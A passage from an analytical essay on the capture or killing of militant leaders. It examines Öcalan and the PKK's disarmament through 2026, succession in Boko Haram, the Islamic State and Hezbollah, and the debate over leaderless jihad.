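Erdoğdu explains these orders as a response to two problems. A leader in prison doesn't know whether his organization will still obey him, and even if it will, the government has no reason to bargain with him until he convinces it of this. An order that his followers dislike helps with both problems. If Öcalan had told the PKK to do something it already wanted, its obedience would have shown very little. By ordering it to abandon territory it had fought over for years, he could both find out how much authority he still had and show it to the government.

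The PKK suffered heavy losses for obeying Öcalan. Turkish forces kept attacking the fighters as they withdrew and killed close to 500 of them. Some commanders refused to leave, and thousands of members, including some of the founders, quit the organization. Erdoğdu argues that these losses made a settlement more likely in the short run, because a weakened group and its imprisoned leader had good reason to accept modest terms. But they also made a military victory more likely, which gave the government less reason to offer any terms, and it chose not to negotiate.

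### The return to war

In September 2002, Öcalan told the PKK to prepare for "legitimate defence" and allowed its fighters back into Turkey. About 1,500 were there by the following summer. By then the organization was deeply divided. At a congress in the autumn of 2003, members who wanted to move away from armed struggle, including Öcalan's brother Osman, won most of the executive positions.

Öcalan supported their hard-line opponents anyway. The leading moderates soon left, and the PKK ended its ceasefire on June 1, 2004. Erdoğdu concludes from the available evidence that Öcalan personally ordered this, even though most of the organization preferred the ceasefire.

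If he is right, the arrest helped stop the war and later helped restart it. Öcalan had already given up most of what he could offer and received nothing, so the threat of violence was his main remaining bargaining tool. Waiting for a better moment is riskier for a prisoner than for a free leader, because a prisoner may lose influence while commanders outside establish themselves. Fighting also gave a divided organization a common purpose.

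Erdoğdu developed this explanation from the same case he uses to illustrate it, as he acknowledges, so its good fit with the events is not an independent test. Some of his evidence about Öcalan's role also comes from Osman Öcalan, who lost the dispute and may have wanted to blame somebody else for the war. This is less of a concern because Erdoğdu compared accounts from opposing factions and found no major contradictions about what happened.

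The government's choices mattered too. If it had negotiated in 1999, Öcalan's arrest might have ended the conflict. Erdoğdu therefore argues that the effect of removing a leader depends on what the state does afterward, and that studies should consider negotiations as well as a group's ability to fight.

### Two centers of authority

Turkish officials began secret talks with the PKK in 2006. They had to deal with both Öcalan, imprisoned on the island of Imrali, and the commanders who ran the organization from outside Turkey. The talks collapsed in 2011, and 2012 was the deadliest year since Öcalan's arrest. In March 2013 he called on the PKK to disarm and withdraw from Turkey, which opened a new peace process that lasted until 2015, when it also collapsed.

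Erdoğdu calls this arrangement dual leadership and thinks it makes peace harder to reach. For example, Öcalan might accept a deal that improved his own conditions, while the commanders might want a guarantee that they could return home safely. A deal that satisfied only Öcalan or only the commanders might fail, whereas a single leader could decide for everyone. The argument is reasonable, but Erdoğdu acknowledges that he cannot show that dual leadership caused the 2015 collapse.

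The government allowed lawyers, politicians and relatives to visit Öcalan during negotiations and restricted visits when fighting intensified. A prisoner's authority therefore depends partly on his jailers, who can let him reach his followers or isolate him.

Erdoğdu expects imprisoned leaders to keep the most influence if they are popular founders who ran their organizations personally. He also mentions Nelson Mandela of the African National Congress and Marwan Barghouti of the Palestinian movement Fatah, who both remained important in negotiations while in prison. Leaders who leave a civilian project can usually be reached too. A coordinator who resigns from an AI project can still explain how something works, recommend a successor or take sides in a dispute, none of which is possible after a sudden death.

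### Öcalan's call to disband

In 2024, Devlet Bahçeli, a Turkish nationalist leader allied with President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, unexpectedly proposed that Öcalan announce the end of the PKK in return for his release. On February 27, 2025, Öcalan called on the PKK to disarm and dissolve. Carnegie Endowment (2025) said his statement probably resulted from intensive negotiations with Turkish officials, and suggested that he hoped for a pardon or at least better prison conditions. This fits Erdoğdu's point that an imprisoned leader has interests that a free one lacks.

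The PKK announced in May 2025 that it would disband. In July, 30 of its members burned their weapons at a ceremony in northern Iraq, and in October the PKK said it was withdrawing its forces from Turkey. The Turkish parliament passed a disarmament law on August 10, 2026, by 468 votes to 88. The law would allow lower-ranking members who had not taken part in killings or other serious crimes to return from Iraq, but it excludes Öcalan and other senior leaders, according to Xinhua's *Turkish parliament passes landmark legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026).

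These provisions do not apply yet. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye enacts legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026), security agencies must first determine that the PKK has ceased to exist in practice and surrendered all its weapons. The National Security Council must then confirm this. The council met on November 26, 2026, but did not give that confirmation.

The PKK left several areas of northern Iraq in October and another 14 shelters on November 18, according to Turkish security sources cited in Daily Sabah's *PKK abandons more shelters in Iraq as terror-free Türkiye gains pace* (2026). Turkish intelligence had planned to monitor 72 PKK positions, according to Kurdistan24's *Turkey to Monitor 72 PKK Camps as Disarmament Process Enters Implementation Phase* (2026). The two reports count different things, so they do not show what share of its positions the PKK has left.

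The remaining dispute is largely about who moves first. Turkey wants proof that the PKK has disarmed before letting members return. Mustafa Karasu, a senior figure who sided with the losing hard-liners at the 2003 congress, argues that the PKK has already done enough for the council to give its confirmation. In an interview covered in Kurdpress's *Karasu* (2026), he complained that the law excludes well-known commanders and leaves members unsure whether they could take part in politics or would face arrest. Both sides have reason to worry. Once fighters surrender their weapons, they cannot easily make the government keep its promises, and if the government lets some fighters return early, it has less power to make the rest disarm.

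More than 27 years after Öcalan's capture, the Turkish state still needs his cooperation. He remains in prison but has moved to new quarters there. After visiting him in November 2026, the pro-Kurdish DEM Party said he wanted to expand his work as a "coordinator for peace and political engagement", according to Cyprus Mail's *Turkish pro-Kurdish party confirms improved conditions for jailed Ocalan* (2026).

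Öcalan's authority has limits, though. Van Wilgenburg (2025) reported in *Abdullah Öcalan* that PKK affiliates in Syria and Iran were refusing to disarm. The PKK may also have had its own reasons to stop fighting. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cornered, Not Conquered* reports that the conflict research organization Crisis Group confirmed the deaths of 312 PKK militants in 2021, more than a third of them experienced commanders. The article rejects the idea that these killings alone forced the PKK to disband, and notes that Jordan's theory predicts the opposite for a group with strong foundations.

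Because Turkey used both capture and killing, the PKK's decision does not clearly show that capture works better. The two may have worked together, with military losses persuading the commanders that the war was not worth continuing and Öcalan's call allowing them to stop without appearing to betray the cause.

### Was the arrest a success?

Cronin treats Öcalan's capture as a case of decapitation that contributed to a group's decline, and the "optimists" Freeman describes cite it too, mainly because a ceasefire followed within months. But an overview from the Combating Terrorism Center notes that the PKK appears under more than one of the six ways Cronin describes groups ending, so she does not attribute its decline to the arrest alone.

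By the two-year test in Jordan's 2009 article, the arrest would be a failure, because the PKK still existed in 2001. Yet Erdoğdu lists her work alongside Cronin's among studies that mention the arrest as a success. The disagreement is therefore better understood as one between tests than between two scholars:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Did violence fall within a year? | Yes, after an initial wave of retaliation |
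| Did the group collapse within two years? | No |
| Did the group go two years without an attack? | Only if the ceasefire held completely |
| Had the war ended ten years later? | No |
| Did the group ever agree to disband? | Yes, after 26 years |

The third test is Price's rule for deciding when a group has ended. If the PKK carried out no attacks for two years during the ceasefire, the rule would date its end to 1999 or soon after, even though the PKK resumed fighting in 2004.

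Assessments of Öcalan's capture differ, and some are mixed. A study from the U.S. Department of Defense (2025) records the PKK's war under Öcalan as a government victory, but also says that his removal brought only a temporary lull and left the political causes of the insurgency in place. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2025) counts the capture as a failure because the group resumed fighting. Erdoğdu thinks the arrest helped to end the conflict in the short run but made it harder to end later. He completed his article before the PKK announced that it would disband, so his long-run verdict may need revising.

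The PKK's decision to disband is weak evidence about the effect of Öcalan's arrest, because it came after wars in Iraq and Syria, two failed rounds of talks and a long Turkish air campaign. Nobody knows whether the PKK would have collapsed, split or fought on under a leader less willing to compromise if Öcalan had died in 1999.

Guzmán and Öcalan both asked their followers to stop fighting, but Guzmán's party split while most of the PKK obeyed. Öcalan then used the same authority to send the PKK back to war. These cases show that a captured leader can continue to lead, and that whether he helps to end the war or prolongs it can depend on what the government offers him. Two cases are too few to show how often an imprisoned leader keeps such power, especially as both men were founders with an unusual hold over their followers.

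## Succession, splintering and radicalization

Guzmán and Öcalan could still send instructions from prison, but when a leader dies, the group's direction depends on who takes over and whether the other members accept that person. Succession is orderly when members already agree on who has the right to choose the new leader, such as a council. Otherwise, several commanders may claim the position. One may defeat the rest, or the losers may leave and form a rival group.

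A group can become more violent on any of these paths. A council might choose a harsher leader than the last one, and commanders competing for the position might use bloody attacks to win recruits. But losing a leader can also unite a group. In *Leadership Targeting* (2021), a roundtable with Tankel and others, Whiteside notes that some removals in Jordan's research backfired because they settled internal disputes the group had been unable to resolve.

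Colin Clarke, a terrorism researcher who also contributed to the roundtable, borrows a classification from Cynthia Irvin's research on nationalist groups. Ideologues reject negotiation, radicals prefer violence but might accept a political solution, and politicos want a settlement. Killing an ideologue could reduce violence if a politico took over. But a government would have to predict who would succeed the ideologue, and the new leader's competence is just as uncertain. A commentary in War on the Rocks points out that when companies replace managers, the new ones can be better or worse than the old.

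Blair, Horowitz and Potter (2022), in *Leadership Targeting and Militant Alliance Breakdown*, argue that removing a leader can also end a group's alliances, because leaders are critical to keeping them together. Price found that groups with allies were less likely to end, so losing allies could weaken a group even if its own members stayed united.

### Was the group already changing?

Suppose a group kills 25 people in one year, 50 in the next and 100 in the third. The government then kills its leader, and the group kills 200 people in the following year. The annual toll doubled after the leader's death, but it was already doubling every year. A jump to 600 would be better evidence that the death made the group more violent.

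Even a sudden jump could have another cause, because governments often kill a leader during a wider offensive. Clarke argues in *Rewind and Reconnoiter* (2024) that killing many civilians and destroying a country's infrastructure can radicalize people who previously had no sympathy for the group. In that case, the offensive would matter more than the leader's absence.

Researchers can compare successful attempts to kill a leader with failed ones, provided that both do similar damage to bystanders. They can also compare units that took orders from the dead leader with units of the same group that did not. Internal letters may be more informative. When a deputy starts bombing markets after succeeding the leader, the leader's death probably mattered if the letters show that he had repeatedly forbidden such bombings, and probably did not if he had already approved them.

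### Attacks on civilians when leaders are weak

In their 2015 article *Explaining Terrorism*, the political scientists Max Abrahms and Philip Potter use principal-agent theory to explain how militant groups choose between civilian and military targets. They argue that groups are more likely to attack civilians when they have a "leadership deficit", meaning that their leaders have little control over ordinary members. A group may have this deficit because it never had a central leadership or because its opponent has damaged that leadership.

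*Why Groups Use Terrorism* (Abrahms, 2015) gives three reasons why ordinary members might prefer civilian targets. They have fewer resources than the leadership, so they choose targets that are easier to hit. They are usually less experienced and may not realize that killing civilians tends to harden governments against a group's demands. They may also commit atrocities to gain status and promotion, but this requires somebody in the group to reward atrocities, so it fits poorly with a leadership that is trying to prevent them.

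Abrahms and Potter first compared militant organizations in the Middle East and North Africa. Stam and Potter (2013) presented an early version of the study, *Explaining Violence Against Civilians*, which covered more than a hundred groups. Groups without centralized leadership were more likely to target civilians. However, such groups may differ from others in many ways, and some may lack central leadership because they are too weak to attack soldiers.

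They then studied groups in the border region of Afghanistan and Pakistan and found that these became much less selective in their violence after drone strikes damaged their leadership. They also examined the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, a Palestinian group that began attacking civilians during the second intifada. In their account, Israeli pressure had weakened the group's leaders so much that they could no longer restrain low-level members who already wanted to attack civilians. But the Brigade was also competing with Hamas for public support at the time, so this case alone cannot show that loss of control was the cause.

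Abrahms and Mierau (2017), in *Leadership Matters*, used a stronger design, comparing what groups did after successful and failed attempts at targeted killing. In both the Afghanistan–Pakistan region and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, groups shifted their attacks from military to civilian targets after a successful strike. Abrahms and Mierau tested several explanations and found the most support for the idea that the strikes empowered less restrained lower-level members.

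The two studies agree, but they are not fully independent because they share an author and a theory, and both use evidence from drone strikes in the same region.

### A larger share is not always more attacks

A shift toward civilian targets is different from an increase in violence. Suppose a group carries out ten attacks a month, two of them on civilians. After its leader's death, half of its attacks are on civilians. At least three different changes could produce that result:

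| | Attacks on military targets | Attacks on civilians | Total | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the leader's death | 8 | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| The group can no longer reach most military targets | 2 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| The group switches targets | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Members add new attacks on civilians | 8 | 8 | 16 | 50% |

If the group can't reach most military targets, civilians are no worse off than before and overall violence falls. If members add new attacks, four times as many attacks hit civilians. Abrahms and Mierau's result is therefore compatible with either a rise or a fall in total attacks, though they describe groups as redirecting their violence, which corresponds to switching targets.

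Rigterink's study is about the total number of attacks. It could not really test for a shift away from military targets, because almost every attack in her data counted as an attack on civilians. Hepworth looked for changes in the type and target of attacks and found no significant ones, but groups that had not lost a leader carried out most of the attacks he counted.

More recent research casts doubt on the assumption that experienced leaders restrain their followers. Logan, Crayne and colleagues (2025) found in *Older and Wiser* that groups with more experienced leaders devoted a larger share of their attacks to soft targets, which are easy to reach and poorly defended. Groups still led by their founder attacked hard targets, such as guarded ones, at lower rates than groups with later leaders. These findings do not directly contradict Abrahms and Mierau, because soft targets are not always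 civilian and the effect of a leader's sudden death may differ from the effect of long experience.

Northeastern University's *Why drone strikes on leaders are a good tactic for fighting ISIS* (2022) presents Abrahms's view that such strikes suit the Islamic State but not every terrorist organization. This is consistent with his theory, because killing a leader who encourages massacres removes no restraint on violence.

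### Boko Haram after Muhammad Yusuf

Muhammad Yusuf, a preacher in northeastern Nigeria, founded the Islamist group known as Boko Haram. In July 2009 his followers fought the security forces in several towns, and hundreds of people died. Soldiers captured Yusuf and handed him to the police, who shot him dead in custody.

The group disappeared from view for about a year, then returned under Yusuf's deputy, Abubakar Shekau, and began a much deadlier campaign of prison breaks, assassinations and bombings. In 2014 it kidnapped 276 schoolgirls from the town of Chibok and killed thousands of people.

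Boko Haram is often cited as an example of a killing that backfired, because Yusuf's death gave his followers a martyr and a grievance. But they had begun a violent revolt before he died. The security forces also killed many ordinary members in the same week, which could have radicalized the survivors even if Yusuf had lived. The worst violence came five years later, when the group was trying to hold territory and fighting local militias that had sided with the government. Yusuf's death may have been necessary for the escalation, but it can hardly explain all of it.

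The case also differs from the one Abrahms and Potter describe, in which a weak leader's men ignore his orders to spare civilians. Shekau openly defended mass killing and kidnapping, so the important change was in who gave the orders.

Shekau's methods eventually split the group. A faction called Ansaru broke away in 2012, partly because his men were killing so many Muslims. Shekau pledged allegiance to the Islamic State in 2015, but the following year the Islamic State named Yusuf's son, Abu Musab al-Barnawi, as leader of its West African branch. Shekau refused to step aside, and the two factions fought. In 2021, Islamic State fighters cornered him and he blew himself up. The breakaway factions objected to the indiscriminate killing of Muslims, so a split does not always produce a more extreme group.

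### The Islamic State and its predecessors

Al-Qaeda in Iraq was already extremely violent before an American strike killed Zarqawi in June 2006. Sectarian killing had surged after the bombing of a Shia shrine in Samarra that February. Civilian deaths kept rising for months after Zarqawi died, but it would be wrong to attribute that trend to his death. It is also hard to tell how the group's own targeting changed, because militant groups claimed responsibility for only 22 percent of suicide bombings, according to a study of suicide bombers in Iraq that Whiteside cites.

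The effect of Zarqawi's death on succession is clearer. Abu Ayub al-Masri took over al-Qaeda in Iraq, and Abu Umar al-Baghdadi became head of the Islamic State of Iraq, the larger organization that absorbed it. Whiteside describes how the movement set out qualifications for its leader, including descent from the Prophet Muhammad's tribe, and tried to attach authority to the office instead of the man. Weber called this process the routinization of charisma, and the group did it deliberately because it expected to lose more leaders.

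Despite these rules, the group suffered heavy losses from 2007 to American and Iraqi forces and to Sunni tribes that had turned against it. Masri and Abu Umar both died in a raid in April 2010. That June, General Ray Odierno, the American commander in Iraq, said that his forces and their Iraqi allies had killed or captured 34 of the group's top 42 leaders in about three months.

The group named Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi as its new head within a month. Four years later he controlled large parts of Iraq and Syria and had declared a caliphate. Succession rules helped the group survive long enough to recover, but its recovery also depended on the departure of American troops from Iraq at the end of 2011, the civil war in Syria, which provided recruits and territory, and prison breaks, which returned experienced members.

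Baghdadi died during an American raid in October 2019. His successor's real identity was secret at first, yet none of the Islamic State's branches, which it calls provinces, renounced its allegiance. That successor and the next two leaders died in 2022 and 2023. Zelin's *The Fate of Global Jihadism Today* describes the current organization as globally integrated. A General Directorate of Provinces coordinates the branches, and regional offices move money and expertise between them.

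By Zelin's figures, the Islamic State claimed 1,218 attacks in 2025, 85 percent of them in Africa and 368 in Nigeria alone. In Iraq, claimed attacks fell from 2,307 in 2019 to 16 in 2025. All the branches lost the same top leaders, so those deaths cannot by themselves explain why the movement almost disappeared in Iraq while thriving in Nigeria. Differences in local governments, rivals and recruits must account for much of the gap, although the Iraqi branch may also have depended more on leaders who were nearby.

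Nobody outside the group seems certain who leads it now. Zelin reports that some American officials are debating whether the caliph is Abdulqadir Mumin, a Somali commander, though he thinks Mumin more likely runs the directorate. The secrecy protects the leader but limits what he can do. In February 2026 the group issued its first leadership address in two years, and Zelin sees signs in its propaganda that it is struggling to keep supporters committed.

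### Hezbollah in 1992 and 2024

Hezbollah is a Lebanese Shia organization with an army, a political party and a network of social services. Iran has supported it since its founding in the 1980s. In February 1992, Israeli helicopters killed Hezbollah's leader, Abbas al-Musawi. Within days, the group's governing council chose Hassan Nasrallah to replace him.

Nasrallah led Hezbollah for 32 years after Israel killed his predecessor, Musawi. The group entered parliament in 1992, fought the Israeli occupation of southern Lebanon until Israel withdrew in 2000, and built up a large arsenal of rockets and missiles. Critics of decapitation often cite Nasrallah as a successor who was more formidable than the man he replaced. But Hezbollah also had Iranian money and a popular cause, and it might have grown just as much under Musawi.

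Israel did far more damage in 2024. In September, thousands of Hezbollah's pagers and radios exploded, killing or injuring many members. Israeli strikes then killed senior commanders of its elite Radwan force and, on September 27, Nasrallah. Hashem Safieddine, whom many expected to succeed him, died in another strike about a week later. Hezbollah named Naim Qassem as its new leader only in late October, and it accepted a ceasefire in November.

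Hezbollah survived but was much weaker. The fall of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, in December 2024 cut its main supply route from Iran. Hezbollah stayed out of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, and that August the Lebanese government told the army to plan the group's disarmament. In November an Israeli strike killed Hezbollah's chief of staff, Haytham Ali Tabatabai. The lasting effects of losing Nasrallah are hard to separate from those of the wider war, especially since fighting has weakened Iran too.

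### What differed between the cases

| Loss | Who was removed | How the group chose a successor | Main support | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hezbollah, 1992 | Leader | Council, within days | Iran | Long-term growth |
| Al-Qaeda in Iraq, 2006 | Leader | Senior members, within days | Mostly local money | Reorganization, then heavy losses |
| Boko Haram, 2009 | Leader and many members | Deputy took over | Mostly local money | Much deadlier campaign, later splits |
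| Islamic State of Iraq, 2010 | Top two leaders and most senior commanders | Council, within a month | Mostly local money | Recovery over several years |
| Hezbollah, 2024 | Leader, likely successor and many commanders | Council, after a month | Iran, with its supply route soon cut | Survival in a weaker state |

Having a named deputy seems less important than having an accepted way to choose a leader. In 1992, Hezbollah's council passed over the deputy leader, Naim Qassem, who eventually took over in 2024, and chose Nasrallah instead. The group stayed together. Boko Haram's deputy succeeded its founder, but when the group's factions turned against him, there was no body they all trusted to choose a replacement. The Islamic State tried to choose one from outside, which led to a war between the factions.

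Outside money can pay fighters and rebuild an arsenal while a new leader establishes himself. It also lets the sponsor influence the succession, because a faction that leaves may lose its funding. But a group that relies on a sponsor is vulnerable to the sponsor's problems, as Hezbollah found after 2024. Groups can also recover without a sponsor, as the Islamic State's predecessor did.

### One leader or a whole layer

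Losing many leaders at once creates a different problem from losing one. Imagine an organization with one leader, five deputies and 25 local commanders. If only the leader dies, a deputy can take over and a commander can replace the deputy, leaving one vacancy among the commanders. If the leader and all five deputies die together, six commanders have to move up. None of them has done a senior job before, and the people who would normally have chosen and trained them are dead.

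Lower-tier leaders may matter more than top leaders for day-to-day attacks. *Targeting Quality or Quantity* (2022) argues that upper-tier leaders delegate operational duties to lower-tier ones for security. If so, killing the top leader might barely affect next month's attacks, while killing several local commanders could stop them. Losing the top leader might hurt the group later, through poor strategy or a quarrel with an ally.

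In Tankel and colleagues' roundtable, Clarke similarly argues that targeted killing worked best against al-Qaeda when the United States removed large parts of the network or people planning attacks abroad. He doesn't consider this leadership decapitation. Specialists can be especially hard to replace. The ICCT, a counterterrorism research center in The Hague, compared Islamic State attacks before and after Baghdadi's death. When one of his successors died, it suggested there might be a brief lull, with fewer bombings and more shootings. That would make sense if making bombs requires skills and planning that shooting doesn't.

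Hezbollah's losses in 2024 fit the idea that removing a whole layer of leaders does more harm, but the Islamic State of Iraq lost most of its senior leaders in 2010 and came back stronger. The outcomes may have differed because American forces were preparing to leave Iraq, whereas Israel kept striking Hezbollah even after the ceasefire. A group can rebuild a whole layer if it has time and enough people to promote. An AI project would face a milder version of this problem if one company hired away most of the project's coordinators in the same month, since they could still answer questions after leaving.

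### Are the failures just more famous?

Shekau, Baghdadi and Nasrallah are well known because their groups became powerful. When a group fades after its leader's death, few people learn the successor's name. Lists of famous failures may therefore make decapitation look more dangerous than it is. Freeman shows that each side of the debate can easily find examples. Those who think decapitation works cite the Real IRA in Ireland and Action Directe in France, neither of which produced a successor as notorious as Shekau.

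A fairer test is to count how many of all the groups that lost a leader became more extreme. In Langdon and colleagues' small sample, movements became less radical after a leadership crisis more often than they became more radical, so the sample gives no reason to think that radicalization is the usual result.

Rare failures can still outweigh common successes. Suppose that 19 out of 20 removals each save 100 lives, while the other puts someone like Shekau in charge and leads to 5,000 more deaths. Together, the 20 removals would cause a net 3,100 deaths. But leaders who stay in place can also build deadlier groups, so the calculation has to include the people whom the removed leaders would have killed.

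## Leaderless resistance and the leaderless jihad debate

Some militants have tried to protect their movements from decapitation by doing without leaders. In leaderless resistance, individuals and small cells share a cause but take no orders from a central command. How well this works depends on what a movement can do without a central command and whether it actually lacks one.

### Two plans for a movement without leaders

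Louis Beam, an American white supremacist, published an essay on leaderless resistance in 1983 and again in 1992. Garfinkel's *Leaderless resistance today* traces the idea to Ulius Amoss, allegedly an American intelligence officer, who feared a Communist takeover in the early 1960s. Beam argued that a hierarchy endangers its members, because an informer or a wiretap can expose the whole chain of command. A cell that has no contact with other cells cannot betray them. According to the think tank FDD (2010), Beam's essay became prominent after he spoke at a meeting of white supremacists in Estes Park, Colorado, in October 1992.

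Cells that never communicate need some other way to coordinate. Beam assumed that people with the same beliefs would react to events in similar ways. Garfinkel adds that readers learn from political tracts which kinds of target to choose, and that news coverage spreads tactics. Sympathizers copy attacks that get attention and forget those that fail.

The Syrian jihadist Abu Musab al-Suri drew up a similar plan. In the early 1980s he took part in a failed Islamist uprising in Syria, and he concluded that secret hierarchical organizations were obsolete because capturing one member put everyone at risk. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Suri's Doctrines for Decentralized Jihadi Training* describes his 1,600-page treatise, which appeared online in January 2005. His slogan was "system, not organization", meaning that leaders would provide doctrine and general guidance while independent cells trained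 at home and chose their own operations. But al-Suri also wanted jihadists to fight openly from permanent bases wherever they could. He recommended individual attacks largely because open wars of this kind were hard to start.

A movement that adopts these plans has no leader to lose, but it gives up most of what a leader provides. Each cell has to find its own money and teach itself. Nobody can connect a skilled bomb maker with people who need one, and Middle East Quarterly describes this kind of matching as a central leadership's most basic contribution.

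Nobody can call off the violence either. Öcalan could order the PKK to stop fighting, but a movement of strangers has no leader for a government to negotiate with. Garfinkel points out that people who become more moderate leave, while their old writings continue to attract recruits. He regards leaderless resistance as an admission of failure, and Beam himself called it "a child of necessity".

### Sageman against Hoffman

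In his 2008 book *Leaderless Jihad*, the psychiatrist and former CIA officer Marc Sageman argued that the main threat to Western countries now came from "bunches of guys", small groups of friends who radicalized one another and planned attacks by themselves, rather than from al-Qaeda's leaders. Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar at Georgetown University, sharply criticized the book in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that al-Qaeda's leaders had regrouped along Pakistan's border with Afghanistan and were directing serious plots again.

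Sageman's and Hoffman's positions were closer than their quarrel suggested. In his reply to Hoffman, Sageman pointed out that in his book he describes al-Qaeda's central organization as "of course not dead", though contained, and recommends capturing or killing its core members. Hoffman answered that Sageman writes in the book's opening paragraph that the threat has changed from a structured group of masterminds to a multitude of local groups.

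Sageman and Hoffman also relied on different evidence. Sageman cited trial transcripts from eight countries. Hoffman cited the London bombings of July 2005 and a plot to blow up airliners over the Atlantic, which British police stopped in August 2006. In both cases, evidence that al-Qaeda's leaders were involved kept emerging afterward, so a plot that at first looks like the work of a few friends may not be. Hoffman also complained that Sageman, who had published his data on individual cases for an earlier book, had not done so this time, so readers could not check his conclusions.

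Part of the disagreement is about whether to count plots or potential deaths. Groups of friends might be behind most plots, while one directed plot might threaten more lives than all of theirs together. Bergen testified to the US Senate that the airliner plot would have killed about 1,500 passengers if all seven planes had gone down. But a plot of that size also involves more people, journeys and messages, which give the police more chances to discover it.

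Some of the evidence used against Sageman did not really test his argument. In *Al Qaeda in Iraq*, Bergen (2008) cited captured files showing that al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch was highly organized, but an insurgent army in Iraq can have a strict hierarchy even if plotters in Europe have none.

### The documents from bin Laden's house

The files that American forces took from bin Laden's house in May 2011 are a better test. *Were Drone Strikes Effective?* (2022) examined more than 400 of these documents, including about 250 letters sent or received by senior al-Qaeda figures. They show that bin Laden was still in charge. He ordered his deputies to replace the head of external operations, the branch responsible for attacks abroad, and rejected both people they suggested to run a large attack in the United States.

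But external operations was barely functioning. Its chief, who took over in early 2008, described himself as "not competent", and in April 2009 he complained that he did not have the people he needed. After he died that December, al-Qaeda struggled to find a good replacement. By late 2010, a senior deputy who already felt overworked had added the job to his own.

The letters support Hoffman's claim that al-Qaeda had functioning leaders and Sageman's that they had trouble attacking the West. Other branches were healthier in 2008 and replaced dead commanders fairly easily. These branches also mattered more to al-Qaeda's daily work, since its financial manager reported in early 2010 that about 80 percent of the budget went to operations in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The worst shortages came later, when drone strikes killed people faster than al-Qaeda could train successors. The letters mostly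 show what senior leaders knew and wrote, so they contain less about what distant followers were doing.

They also help with a disagreement about al-Suri's influence. Cruickshank and Hage Ali (2007), in *Abu Musab Al Suri*, call him the main architect of al-Qaeda's structure after 2001. The Hudson Institute's *How Al-Qaeda Works* argues that al-Qaeda considered leaderless jihad unworkable and instead followed the principle of "centralization of decision and decentralization of execution". Bin Laden's insistence on approving appointments fits the second account better. Al-Qaeda scattered its people and gave commanders a good deal of freedom, but its leaders still expected to set the strategy.

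### Al-Qaeda after bin Laden

Later evidence contradicts Gerges's claim in *The Future of Al Qaeda*, written after bin Laden's death, that the organization "no longer exists". Zelin cites a United Nations assessment that al-Qaeda and its affiliates have about 25,000 potential fighters, compared with an estimated 500 operatives in 2001. The comparison exaggerates al-Qaeda's growth, because many of these fighters belong to regional insurgencies with their own origins and aims. Even so, the affiliates are powerful. The Malian affiliate blockaded the country's fuel imports in September 2025 and destroyed more than 300 tankers, and the Somali affiliate has encircled Somalia's capital.

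Clarke (2021), in *Killing Terrorist Leaders Is No Silver Bullet*, observes that bin Laden's death had little impact on al-Qaeda's affiliates in the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara that includes Mali. Unlike Sageman's groups of friends, these affiliates have commanders, collect taxes and run large military operations, so bin Laden's death doesn't show that they could manage without leaders of their own. Al-Qaeda's center has become quiet and somewhat peripheral, and the regional organizations are now the strongest part of the movement, though neither Sageman nor Hoffman gave them the main role in his argument.

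### Directed and inspired attacks

The Islamic State, whose succession rules helped it survive the loss of several leaders, both directs attacks and encourages sympathizers to act alone. Four recent attacks that Zelin describes show the range:

| Attack | Connection to the Islamic State | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Kerman, Iran, January 2024 | Its Khorasan branch, based in Afghanistan | 94 |
| Concert hall near Moscow, March 2024 | The same branch | More than 140 |
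| New Orleans, January 2025 | The attacker pledged allegiance; the group claimed to have inspired him | 14 |
| Bondi Beach, Sydney, December 2025 | A father and son who may have trained in the Philippines | 15 |

The two attacks by an organized branch killed far more people, but four cases are too few to establish an average. Lone attackers have occasionally come close to the toll in Kerman. In July 2016 a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and in 2011 a far-right extremist working alone killed 77 in Norway.

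Older cases give a similar impression. Garfinkel lists six Islamist attacks or plots against American or Jewish targets between 1992 and 2002 that had no obvious organization behind them. Four were shootings, which killed six people in total, and two were bomb plots that the police stopped. By comparison, al-Qaeda's bombings of two American embassies in 1998 killed 224 people. Isolated plotters have to build a bomb without help or expose themselves by looking for help.

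Lone attackers seem more important where police prevent organizations from operating openly. Zelin notes that jihadist groups have not carried out a directed mass-casualty attack in the United States since 2001, so inspired attackers account for the deaths there. Worldwide, organized branches, especially the Islamic State's in Africa, are far more active than lone attackers.

All such comparisons depend on correctly identifying who acted alone. When a gunman killed the far-right rabbi Meir Kahane in New York in 1990, the police thought he had acted alone. Garfinkel describes how 47 boxes of evidence from the gunman's apartment later connected him to an international network. Remote guidance makes this even harder. A sympathizer in Europe may attack alone after weeks of messages from a planner in another country, and if investigators never find the messages, the attack will count as leaderless.

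Soon after bin Laden's death, CTC Sentinel (2011) warned that al-Qaeda hoped a stream of small attacks would distract intelligence agencies from a major plot. No such plan has succeeded in the United States, but the idea shows why an organization might encourage lone attackers without wanting to become leaderless.

### The organizers behind leaderless movements

Beam wrote as though independent cells would have no leaders, but he was also gaining influence by telling them what to do. The historian Kathleen Belew argues in Boston Review that leaderless resistance let white power activists disguise how organized they were. In Wiener's *The White Power Movement From Reagan to Trump*, she says that attackers the press described as loners were connected.

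The animal rights campaign Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty said it had no official members and denied knowing who committed crimes on its behalf. Yet Garfinkel points out that somebody controlled its websites, obtained confidential documents and told thousands of subscribers when and where to protest.

The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) claimed responsibility for arson and sabotage against businesses and government agencies that it accused of harming the environment. It described itself as a set of anonymous cells with no central leadership. Press officers publicized the attacks and said they did not know who had carried them out. Garfinkel quotes an FBI estimate that the ELF and the allied Animal Liberation Front committed about 600 crimes between 1996 and the early 2000s, causing more than $42 million in damage. A single fire at a ski resort in Vail, Colorado, in 1998 accounted for $12 million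 of that.

When Garfinkel wrote about the Vail fire, nobody had proved who set it. In January 2006, federal prosecutors indicted 11 people over a series of attacks in the western United States between 1996 and 2001. The group, which called itself "the Family", was responsible for the Vail fire and at least three others on Garfinkel's list of ELF actions. Its members knew one another, planned together and met to teach one another techniques. The four fires account for about $15.4 million, or 88 percent, of the $17.4 million in damage for which the list gives figures.

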